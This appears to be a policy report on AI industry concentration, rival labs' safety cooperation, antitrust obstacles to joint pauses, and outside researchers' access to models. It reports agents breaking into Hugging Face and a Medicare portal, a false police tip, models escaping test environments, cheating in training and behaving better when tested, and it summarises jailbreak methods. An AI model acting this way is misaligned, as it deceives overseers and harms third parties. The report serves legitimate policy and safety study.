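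Gray Swan's misuse tests have the same difficulty. In a public contest in November, people tried to make 24 models break their safety rules. They succeeded in 0.3 per cent of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4 per cent against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an Nvidia model. Developers of closed models can add classifiers and monitoring, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Some of the difference between open and closed models may therefore come from how companies release them.

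A low cheating rate matters beyond the task at hand. According to InternetUA, a study Anthropic published in August found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. However, a model may behave better when it recognises a test, so cheating rates could be higher in real use.

Commercial incentives could explain the pattern at least as well as budgets do. OpenAI and Anthropic sell agents to businesses, which notice when an agent deletes the wrong file or fakes a result, so both companies have a strong reason to train agents not to do this. They have less reason to fix faults that their customers never see, and a test of ordinary office and programming tasks would mostly miss those faults.

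## Cases of rival AI firms cooperating on safety

A company unwilling to slow down alone could agree with its rivals to slow down together. Supporters of concentration argue that five firms can reach such an agreement more easily than fifty. Rival AI developers have cooperated on safety several times since 2023, but mostly in ways that required little sacrifice. They have shared test methods and some information about threats, and have signed general promises, but they have not announced any agreement to delay a model.

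### Sharing ways to test models

Rivals can share a test method fairly easily, because it reveals little about their products. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta later joined. A technical report from the Forum describes a way to measure whether a model would help someone carry out a biological attack. Novices attempt a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without it, and the testers measure the difference in success rates. When several developers run the same test, outsiders can compare the results, and a small developer doesn't have to design its own test.

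OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were too willing to help simulated users with harmful requests, including planning attacks. OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models resisted some jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) less well than o3 did. The Claude models also refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's models refused less often but made up more facts.

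Each company's tests therefore found weaknesses in models the other was already selling. It is less clear how much of this the developers already knew. For example, Anthropic found that nearly all the models flattered users too much, but OpenAI had already withdrawn an overly flattering version of GPT-4o that April. Still, the exercise shows one advantage of having more than one frontier developer, since a monopolist would have no rival with comparable tests.

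The exercise covered only publicly released models. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests the companies may have feared that working on unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention. Commercial secrecy could explain the choice just as well. In August 2025 *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing it of breaking terms that forbid using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests.

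### Sharing information about incidents and threats

Information about incidents is more sensitive, because it can expose a weakness, an unreleased ability or a customer. But sharing it lets other companies look for the same fault before it causes harm. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes cooperation between the frontier developers as limited, and notes that neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up belongs to the forum.

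Cooperation is most clearly lacking on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Chinese developers have used false accounts and other deceptive methods to distill American models. Each American company sees only the suspicious accounts on its own service, so it would help to exchange network addresses, patterns of use and "hashed" prompts, which are scrambled so that companies can check whether they received the same request without revealing its text. Yet Chris Meserole, the forum's director, told Congress that members had been cautious even about discussing ways to spot distillation, and had not yet talked about countermeasures. He blamed antitrust law, which prohibits agreements and mergers that harm competition.

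Distillation matters for safety because it can move dangerous abilities into open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards. It also limits what one careful company can do. At first, Anthropic gave its Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking, only to trusted partners who used it to strengthen defences. But if a rival sells an equally capable model to everyone, distillers can copy that one instead.

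A company can also publish details of an incident without an agreement with its rivals. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed cases in 2026 in which models got out of their test environments. Unlike an exchange between six large companies, publication reaches universities and small developers. It also reaches attackers, so companies have good reason to keep some details private until they have fixed the problem.

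### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It asks each company for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks that these controls work
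- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety. The accord creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The accord also does not require companies to publish their audit results, as Gan notes, so outsiders may never learn whether a company has kept its word.

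In Gan's model, the accord leaves the race unchanged because each lab gains as much as before from going faster. Even if the four layers became law, each lab could still choose its speed. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, gave the companies credit for accepting responsibility.

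The accord between six companies is weak evidence that concentration helps companies agree quickly, because larger groups have made similar promises. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, and eight more joined them that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). An agreement that cost its members money would be a harder test.

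### The debate about slowing down

The idea of a joint slowdown is older than the accord. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. In 2026 the companies themselves began to discuss a slowdown, partly because AI was speeding up their own research.

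Anthropic published an essay that summer saying it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) lists the essay's conditions. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same rules and confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic argued that a pause by one company alone would mainly change which company was in front.

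By late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international system that could slow AI development. In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Pachocki and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also called for an international body that could slow development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. Amodei,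 whom Basu calls the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, was therefore no longer the only AI leader arguing for it.

OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits would rise over time, but developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before each step. This kind of limit requires a measure of capability that every company accepts. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that consistently gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, while a better model that gives it a probability of one in two has a perplexity of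 2. Because better models have lower perplexity, a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a perplexity limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at writing software without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

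The exchange is encouraging in one respect, because two close rivals publicly discussed how to measure a shared limit and one of them released data to help. But the companies have not agreed on what to measure, and they would still have to agree on where to set the limit, what counts as an adequate safeguard and what to do about anyone who exceeds the limit.

### Whether a slowdown would entrench the leaders

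Some critics think a slowdown would mainly benefit the companies that proposed it. In the NPR report *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) describes the objection that a slowdown could consolidate the power of the frontier laboratories just as many others are trying to catch up.

Whether this is right depends on which companies have to slow down. If only the leaders paused, makers of open-weight models working at their current speed would catch up in about four months. That would make the field less concentrated, but it might also put dangerous abilities into models that anyone can download. These makers might slow down too, because they learn partly from the leaders' newest models.

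The objection is stronger against a limit that applies to everyone. A newcomer couldn't overtake the leaders by building a more capable model, and the leaders would keep their customers, data and computers. If each step also required expensive evidence of safety, the richest companies could afford it first. A common limit could therefore reduce racing but also strengthen the same few firms. Publicly funding safety tests and giving small developers a say in the rules would each reduce the second effect.

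### Why a joint delay looks like a cartel

Even if the companies agreed on a measure and a limit, American antitrust law might stop them. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat some agreements as illegal "per se", so the companies cannot defend them by pointing to good effects. Price fixing is the best-known example, and agreeing to limit output is another.

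A joint pause is an agreement to limit output. Suppose three developers could each release a better model in January, but they agree to wait until July. For six months customers must use the older models, and none of the developers risks losing customers to a better one. Three companies that only wanted to earn more from their old models could make the same agreement. A court that applied antitrust law's per se rule would not ask whether the motive was safety or profit.

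A safety argument might fail even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering could endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is good, so companies cannot argue that it is too dangerous for their industry. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from them. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out, and anyone who won a private case against it could claim three times their losses.

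The legal risk depends on how companies organise a pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers then stop work on similar models until someone finds a way to make them safe. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If the companies sign a contract with each other, the risk is high. Each company could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and tell them when to stop. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still restrict another's products.

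Written terms, inspections and penalties would make rivals more likely to keep to an agreed pause, but they would also prove that an agreement exists, which would make the pause easier to challenge in court. Milder arrangements have the same problem. For example, companies might want to give the government 90 days to examine each new model instead of the 30 days in a voluntary federal scheme. A company that did so alone could lose two months to its rivals, but if they all agreed to do it, they would be agreeing to delay their products.

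Sharing test methods carries much less legal risk because it doesn't restrict what anyone sells. Sharing incident data is also fairly safe if companies share only what they need to fix a fault, but it becomes riskier when the data includes release dates, prices or customers. For instance, companies could use a shared list of accounts suspected of distillation to stop theft, but also to shut out a legitimate competitor.

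### The withdrawn guidelines and the proposed protections

In December 2024 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors as outdated. Andrew Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal. The withdrawal did not change the law, but it made it harder for companies to predict which joint projects the agencies would challenge.

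The old guidelines would not have solved the problem for frontier AI. They described "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would normally leave alone. One covered companies that together held no more than 20 per cent of each market affected, but by Menlo Ventures' figures OpenAI and Anthropic had 57 per cent of business use between them. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent competitors had the means to do similar work. If only the five American frontier developers count, at most two of them could have worked together under this rule. Neither zone covered agreements that are illegal per se. So although concentration leaves fewer companies to persuade, it also makes their cooperation more suspect under antitrust law.

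In 2026 the agencies opened a joint public inquiry into new guidelines. The research organisation RAND and several other groups asked them to cover cooperation on AI risks. The agencies had issued no guidance on this by late July, when members of both parties in Congress introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act.

The bill would create a safe harbour, which protects companies from legal action if they meet certain conditions. It lists six kinds of risk, including help with weapons of mass destruction, serious threats to infrastructure, and loss of the ability to oversee or switch off an AI system. Companies of any size could share information, help each other and coordinate delays to reduce these risks. They would have to prove they acted in good faith and only for that purpose, and tell the Department of Justice before any joint delay. The department could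 still ask a court to stop them. These conditions seem sensible, but most companies mix safety with commercial motives and may struggle to prove they had only one purpose. The Just Security article supporting the bill is not neutral, since its authors' institute advised the bill's sponsors.

Cybersecurity offers a precedent for letting rival AI firms cooperate on safety. In 2014, US antitrust agencies said that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Companies still worried about private lawsuits and state law, so Congress added a legal exemption in 2015, 20 months after the agencies' statement. That is a long time in AI. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already offers some help. It brings qualifying joint research projects under the rule of reason and limits damages to actual losses, but it excludes agreements that restrict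 output. Companies can also ask the Department of Justice to review a plan in advance, though the answer often takes months.

### A real obstacle or a convenient one

AI companies' antitrust worries seem to be real, and not only an excuse for avoiding costly safety work. The companies have a strong commercial interest in stopping distillation, yet Meserole testified that they don't cooperate freely even on that. Just Security also reports that employees of leading developers often give their lawyers' concerns as a central reason for not cooperating more.

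Much of this evidence comes from people who want the law changed, and companies would profit from being allowed to act together against distillers. Neither Felstead nor Just Security cites a case of an authority suing AI developers for cooperating on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without a new antitrust exemption, and any company can publish its test methods and incidents on its own. When companies don't take these lawful steps, commercial secrecy is a better explanation than antitrust law.

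Antitrust law is a more convincing explanation for the lack of a joint pause, but not the only one. The companies also have no agreed way to verify that rivals have stopped, and each would lose revenue. An exemption would remove only the legal obstacle. It would help most with detailed exchanges about unreleased models, where researchers are already willing to talk and a lawyer's refusal may be the only obstacle.

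### Whether fewer firms agree more easily

Economists have a simple model of why small groups keep agreements better. Suppose that N firms share a yearly profit equally while they all keep to an agreement. A firm that cheats takes the whole profit for one year, after which the agreement collapses and nobody earns anything. If δ is the value today of one dollar of next year's profit, no firm gains from cheating as long as

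δ ≥ 1 − 1/N.

For two firms to keep the agreement, each must value a dollar next year at 50 cents or more today. That minimum rises to 80 cents with five firms and 90 cents with ten. Firms in a smaller group need less patience because each has a larger share to lose.

In this model, if having fewer firms helps them keep a promise about safety, it also helps them keep a promise to raise prices, because the purpose of the agreement makes no difference. Firms can also collude in the same meetings where they cooperate on other things. German carmakers agreed to limit the size of their exhaust-cleaning fluid tanks during regular technical meetings, where they also discussed legitimate common standards.

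A pause would be harder to keep than a price agreement because a company that secretly kept working might gain a lead that the others could never close. In the model's terms, it would keep the whole profit forever instead of for one year, so cheating would be more profitable than cooperating even with only two firms. The model leaves out the danger of a catastrophe, which gives each firm another reason to pause. But it shows why having fewer firms won't make a pause hold unless they can detect cheating early.

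Mutual inspection would be easier with fewer firms. Five laboratories inspecting each other would form 10 pairs, and ten laboratories would form 45. A common inspector would need to make only five or ten inspections, respectively, so a trusted one could provide much of the practical benefit of concentration without any mergers. Finding an inspector that companies in both the United States and China would accept is a much harder problem, which would remain even if each country had only one frontier developer.

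The cases so far fit the idea that small groups can cooperate more closely. Two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, tested each other's models, six exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, and fifteen signed the general promises of 2023. But the cases are few, and other differences could explain the pattern. For example, several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, which may have made the joint testing easier to arrange.

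A small group can also gain more influence over the rules. The six companies that signed the accord are supposed to set safety standards together, and Congress may later turn those standards into law. Large developers can afford outside auditors and special board committees, while a start-up might have neither. The signatories also include Nvidia, which sells more chips when AI developers expand faster. Standards written by this group could improve safety and still overemphasize precautions that suit its members. Universities, small developers and the public would have a better chance of correcting this if the companies published their drafts and meeting minutes. Publishing them would also make it harder to hide an agreement on prices or release dates.

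## What outside researchers can examine, and what they have found

When a few companies write shared safety standards, outsiders need a way to check whether the companies meet them. But those companies own the most capable models, so they largely decide who may study the models, how closely and for how long. Outside researchers have found serious flaws with very little access, but they can seldom study a model before its release, and they usually hear about accidents inside a company only when the company reports them.

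### Levels of access

Researchers describe access to a model in terms borrowed from software testing. With black-box access, they can send a model requests and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some information about its internal workings, such as the probability it gave each possible next word. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its trained parameters and activations (the numbers it computes while working on a request). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how a company built, tested and uses the model.

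The table shows what each kind of access allows, and who usually has it for closed frontier models:

| Access to | What a researcher can do with it | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat | Try requests by hand, with all the company's filters in place | Anyone with an account |
| Programming interface | Run thousands of requests and measure how often a fault occurs | Paying customers |
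| Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) | Look for abilities that safety training hid but did not remove | Customers, for some models |
| Internal activations | Look for knowledge or aims that the answers don't reveal | Staff and very few outsiders |
| Training data | Trace a fault to its source, or check whether the model had already seen the test questions | Staff |
| Usage records | Study how people use the model and what harm results | Staff |
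| Unreleased models | Find dangers before the public meets them | Staff and selected testers |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can reveal a fault but can't rule one out, because nobody can try every possible request. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 100,000 conversations of a certain kind. A tester who runs 10,000 of them has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the public has ten million such conversations a day, the model will misbehave in about 100 of them.

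White-box access lets a tester examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. For example, an auditor with black-box access can test whether a model panders to users' politics only by comparing the answers that conservative and liberal users get. With white-box access, the auditor can also train a simple program to predict a user's politics from the model's activations. If the program fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so is unlikely to pander to them. White-box access also makes attacks stronger, because testers can use an algorithm to calculate which changes to a request would make a forbidden answer more likely, instead of guessing.

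Companies have sometimes argued against giving this much access. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. But black-box tests do have advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats them as the minimum for a useful audit, and points out that they show how a system really behaves and carry fewer risks than deeper access. Methods for reading activations can add to ordinary tests but are still too unreliable to replace them.

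### What evaluators get in practice

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and only a few got early access to models. Companies often updated their systems without giving evaluators a chance to repeat their tests. Participation was voluntary, and evaluators depended on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

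Outside testers also had little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, testers can run the tests they already have, but they usually can't design new ones or repeat those that failed. Apollo Research, one of the groups testing Claude Sonnet 4.5, was concerned that the model deceived people so rarely in its tests partly because it recognised them as tests, and a few more days of the same tests would not have settled that question.

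Access improved for a few evaluators in autumn 2026. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have prevented incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It called for evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. In October, Anthropic began giving such access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

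In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but finds that the agreements do not give them the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

These arrangements are much better than a week of black-box testing. They also show that competition can help, since Altman made his promise in response to Anthropic's. But the companies chose their evaluators, and only a few organisations benefit. More access doesn't guarantee good research either. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure the results are useful, and Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face told TechCrunch that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests.

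### Terms of service and the research safe harbour

Researchers whom companies haven't invited to test their models have to use the products those companies sell, under rules meant to stop criminals. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven developers. The terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of what a safety tester needs to do, such as trying to get past a model's safeguards. A company could close the account of a researcher who broke these terms, or sue.

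Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. They name only one case, that of the artist Reid Southen, a co-author. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account, without warning or explanation, during tests of whether its image generator copied existing work. Other researchers described avoiding the most sensitive topics, or sharing results only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, so it can't show how common the problem was. It also leaves out people whom the rules discouraged from starting such research.

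They propose a research safe harbour, in which a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, protect users' privacy and usually keep the details secret for an agreed period, often 90 days. To tell researchers from criminals, companies could let universities or non-profits approve accounts and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta has already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data.

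OpenAI responded to an early draft of Longpre and colleagues' paper by extending its legal protection to "academic model safety research", though the researchers found the scope unclear. Anthropic and Meta had narrower protections, mainly for ordinary computer security, and kept the sole right to decide whether someone had acted in good faith, which gives little assurance to a researcher whose results embarrass the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still asking governments and developers to create safe harbours.

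A company can also obstruct research by accident. In mid-2026 Anthropic introduced a policy that let its product silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. A safety researcher whose work resembled a competitor's might have measured a weakened model without knowing it. Anthropic withdrew the policy after researchers criticized it.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

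Outsiders can learn a lot from companies' documents if the companies publish them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators, covering how they build a model, what they say about its abilities and risks, and what happens after release. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), reports a drop to about 41.

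Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon each lost between 2 and 6. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* cautions that the 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators. The list of companies also changed, and Wan and colleagues had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Mistral. The fall from 58 to 41 therefore exaggerates how much information companies withdrew, but they did withdraw some. AI21 Labs, one of the top three, published its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

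The five giants in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle, between IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. The three most open companies mainly serve businesses, so demanding customers may increase transparency more than a company's size does.

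Developers disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use. No company said enough about whether its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so outsiders can't tell whether a good score reflects ability or memorized answers. The secrecy about use also helps explain why Strauss and colleagues found so little research on deployed systems.

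### Three findings from outside the companies

Outsiders with only ordinary customer access have found important flaws. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong and colleagues used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests into languages with little text online, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then sent them to GPT-4 and translated its answers back. GPT-4 gave harmful help with fewer than 1 per cent of the requests in English, but with 79 per cent when the researchers could try several of these languages for each request. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 extensively before release, but the model's safeguards did not work well in languages that its safety training had mostly neglected.

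Another group used the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold for GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi and colleagues, 2023) reports that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, removed most of the model's safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless examples also weakened them, though much less, so an ordinary business could make a model less safe without meaning to.

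In 2023 David Thiel of Stanford University examined LAION-5B, a public collection of links to billions of images that developers had used to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. He compared the images with digital fingerprints of known child abuse material and confirmed more than 1,000 matches. The collection's makers took it offline. Casper and colleagues cite this as an example of harmful content that nobody had noticed in a widely used dataset. Thiel could run this check only because the dataset was public, and outsiders can't do the same with the data used to train GPT-6 or Claude.

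All three findings date from 2023, and developers have added stronger safeguards since. The findings can't show that outsiders find more flaws than company staff do, because companies may fix many flaws without publishing them. They do show that a company's own team can miss simple flaws. A tester needed only a free translation tool to find the language flaw, which suggests that having many different testers can matter as much as having a large budget.

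### Open-weight models as research material

A researcher who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access without asking anyone. They can study its activations, remove its safeguards and publish everything they did. The developer can't close the researcher's account, change the model halfway through an experiment or withdraw it before someone else repeats the work. According to Longpre and colleagues, this made Meta's Llama 2 a favourite for outside safety research.

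Some of what outside researchers learn from open-weight models also applies to closed ones. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used the parameters of Vicuna, a small open-weight model, to find strings of apparent nonsense that made it answer harmful requests. They then tried the strings on closed models. The attack worked on GPT-4 in about half of cases but on Claude 2 in only about 2 per cent. One possible reason is that Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, so it may have shared weaknesses with OpenAI's models.

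Researchers can therefore use open-weight models to discover that a type of flaw exists, but these models are poor for estimating how common the flaw is in a particular closed product, which has its own filters and monitoring. Some dangers may also appear only in the most capable models. The open models' lag of about four months is short for academic research, which often takes longer to publish, but too long for finding a danger before release.

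Developers that release a model's weights often don't fully disclose its training data either. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of 16 notable open releases included all the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30 points in the Transparency Index, even though they released their models' weights.

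### Two incidents that outsiders learned of late

Outside researchers cannot learn what a company's internal agents have done by studying open-weight models or running black-box tests. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending in Australia. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

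OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of agent runs. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first noticed it the following afternoon. The government was also slow, as the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

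Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent read patients' records. Services Australia could examine its own server and confirm the weakness, but only OpenAI had the full record of what its agent did.

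In a smaller incident in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed the incident in October, along with other cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

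The companies deserve credit for these disclosures. Both searched their old records and published embarrassing results. By mid-October, OpenAI had described 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune. Without OpenAI's review, the Australian government might never have learned of the breach. A company that didn't search would have had nothing to report and might have looked safer. Dividing the industry among more companies wouldn't solve this problem, because each would still hold the only full record of what its own agents did.

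### What state laws require

Some American states now require part of this disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, about as much as Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

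Illinois goes further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law also takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits could give outsiders a right to information that they now get only by invitation. Their reliability will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors, as it did in the Gujarat trial.

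These laws might not have made OpenAI report the Medicare breach sooner. As enacted, SB 53 counts an event as a critical safety incident mainly if it causes death, injury or a catastrophe, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An agent that breaks into a foreign government's website and harms nobody would probably not qualify. Safety researchers can use such near misses to find a weakness before it causes serious harm. The law also has developers report to California's authorities but does not require them to warn the owner of the affected system.

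### Leaks, and the advantage of having few developers to inspect

Companies have good reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues say that a tester who sees the probabilities behind a model's answers can sometimes work out the model's size and design. Someone who studies a company's safety filters learns how to get past them, and a dishonest tester with a version of the model that never refuses requests could use it to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies might also accidentally pass one company's methods to another.

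Most of these risks have partial remedies. A company can let researchers run white-box experiments through a special interface while the parameters stay on its own servers. It can also give them a mock model to develop their tests on, then run the finished tests on the real one. For the most sensitive material, evaluators can work on the company's premises, as international nuclear inspectors do. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because competitors regularly try to hire them. However, building an interface that is both flexible and secure is an unsolved research problem, and supervising visitors takes staff time.

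Concentration makes outside evaluation easier. If each developer needs a resident team of six, the size of METR's at Anthropic, five developers need 30 evaluators and 100 developers need 600. There probably aren't 600 people with the right skills, and each extra team is another possible source of leaks. A small group of evaluators can also compare companies, as METR may be able to do with Anthropic and OpenAI.

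Having few developers makes inspection easier, but a developer can still refuse it, and if one of five companies does, an evaluator can't examine a large part of the frontier. The advantage of concentration is therefore much greater when the law gives evaluators a right of access. Even then, six people inside a company can't replace the many outsiders who try things that nobody there has thought of. Those outsiders need access that is less sensitive, such as a stable version of a released model and a promise that the company won't close their accounts.

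### A publicly resourced research commons

Outside researchers would also depend less on the companies if they had their own resources. In the July 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the entrepreneur Andy Konwinski proposes a "research commons" that would bring together researchers from many institutions. Governments, charities and companies would provide money, frontier-scale computing power and access to the best models.

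Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, but argues that safety comes from correcting errors, which requires many capable people who can openly challenge each other's assumptions. A few companies decide who can work at the frontier and what they can research. Konwinski contrasts this with the early internet, where open protocols let people build new services without asking a telephone company. The comparison is weaker for safety than for innovation, since a badly designed website can't do as much damage as a dangerous model.

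The commons would have less money than the largest laboratories, and Konwinski hopes this would push researchers towards methods that the companies overlook. The patent evidence from the Bell breakup makes that plausible. Even a modest commons of $1 billion a year could supply about 1,700 outside researchers with $600,000 of AI each, the amount the median OpenAI researcher uses in a year. Small public projects already exist. AI developers donate computing credits to researchers through the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, and a public consortium in Switzerland has trained a national model and released its parameters, data and training code.

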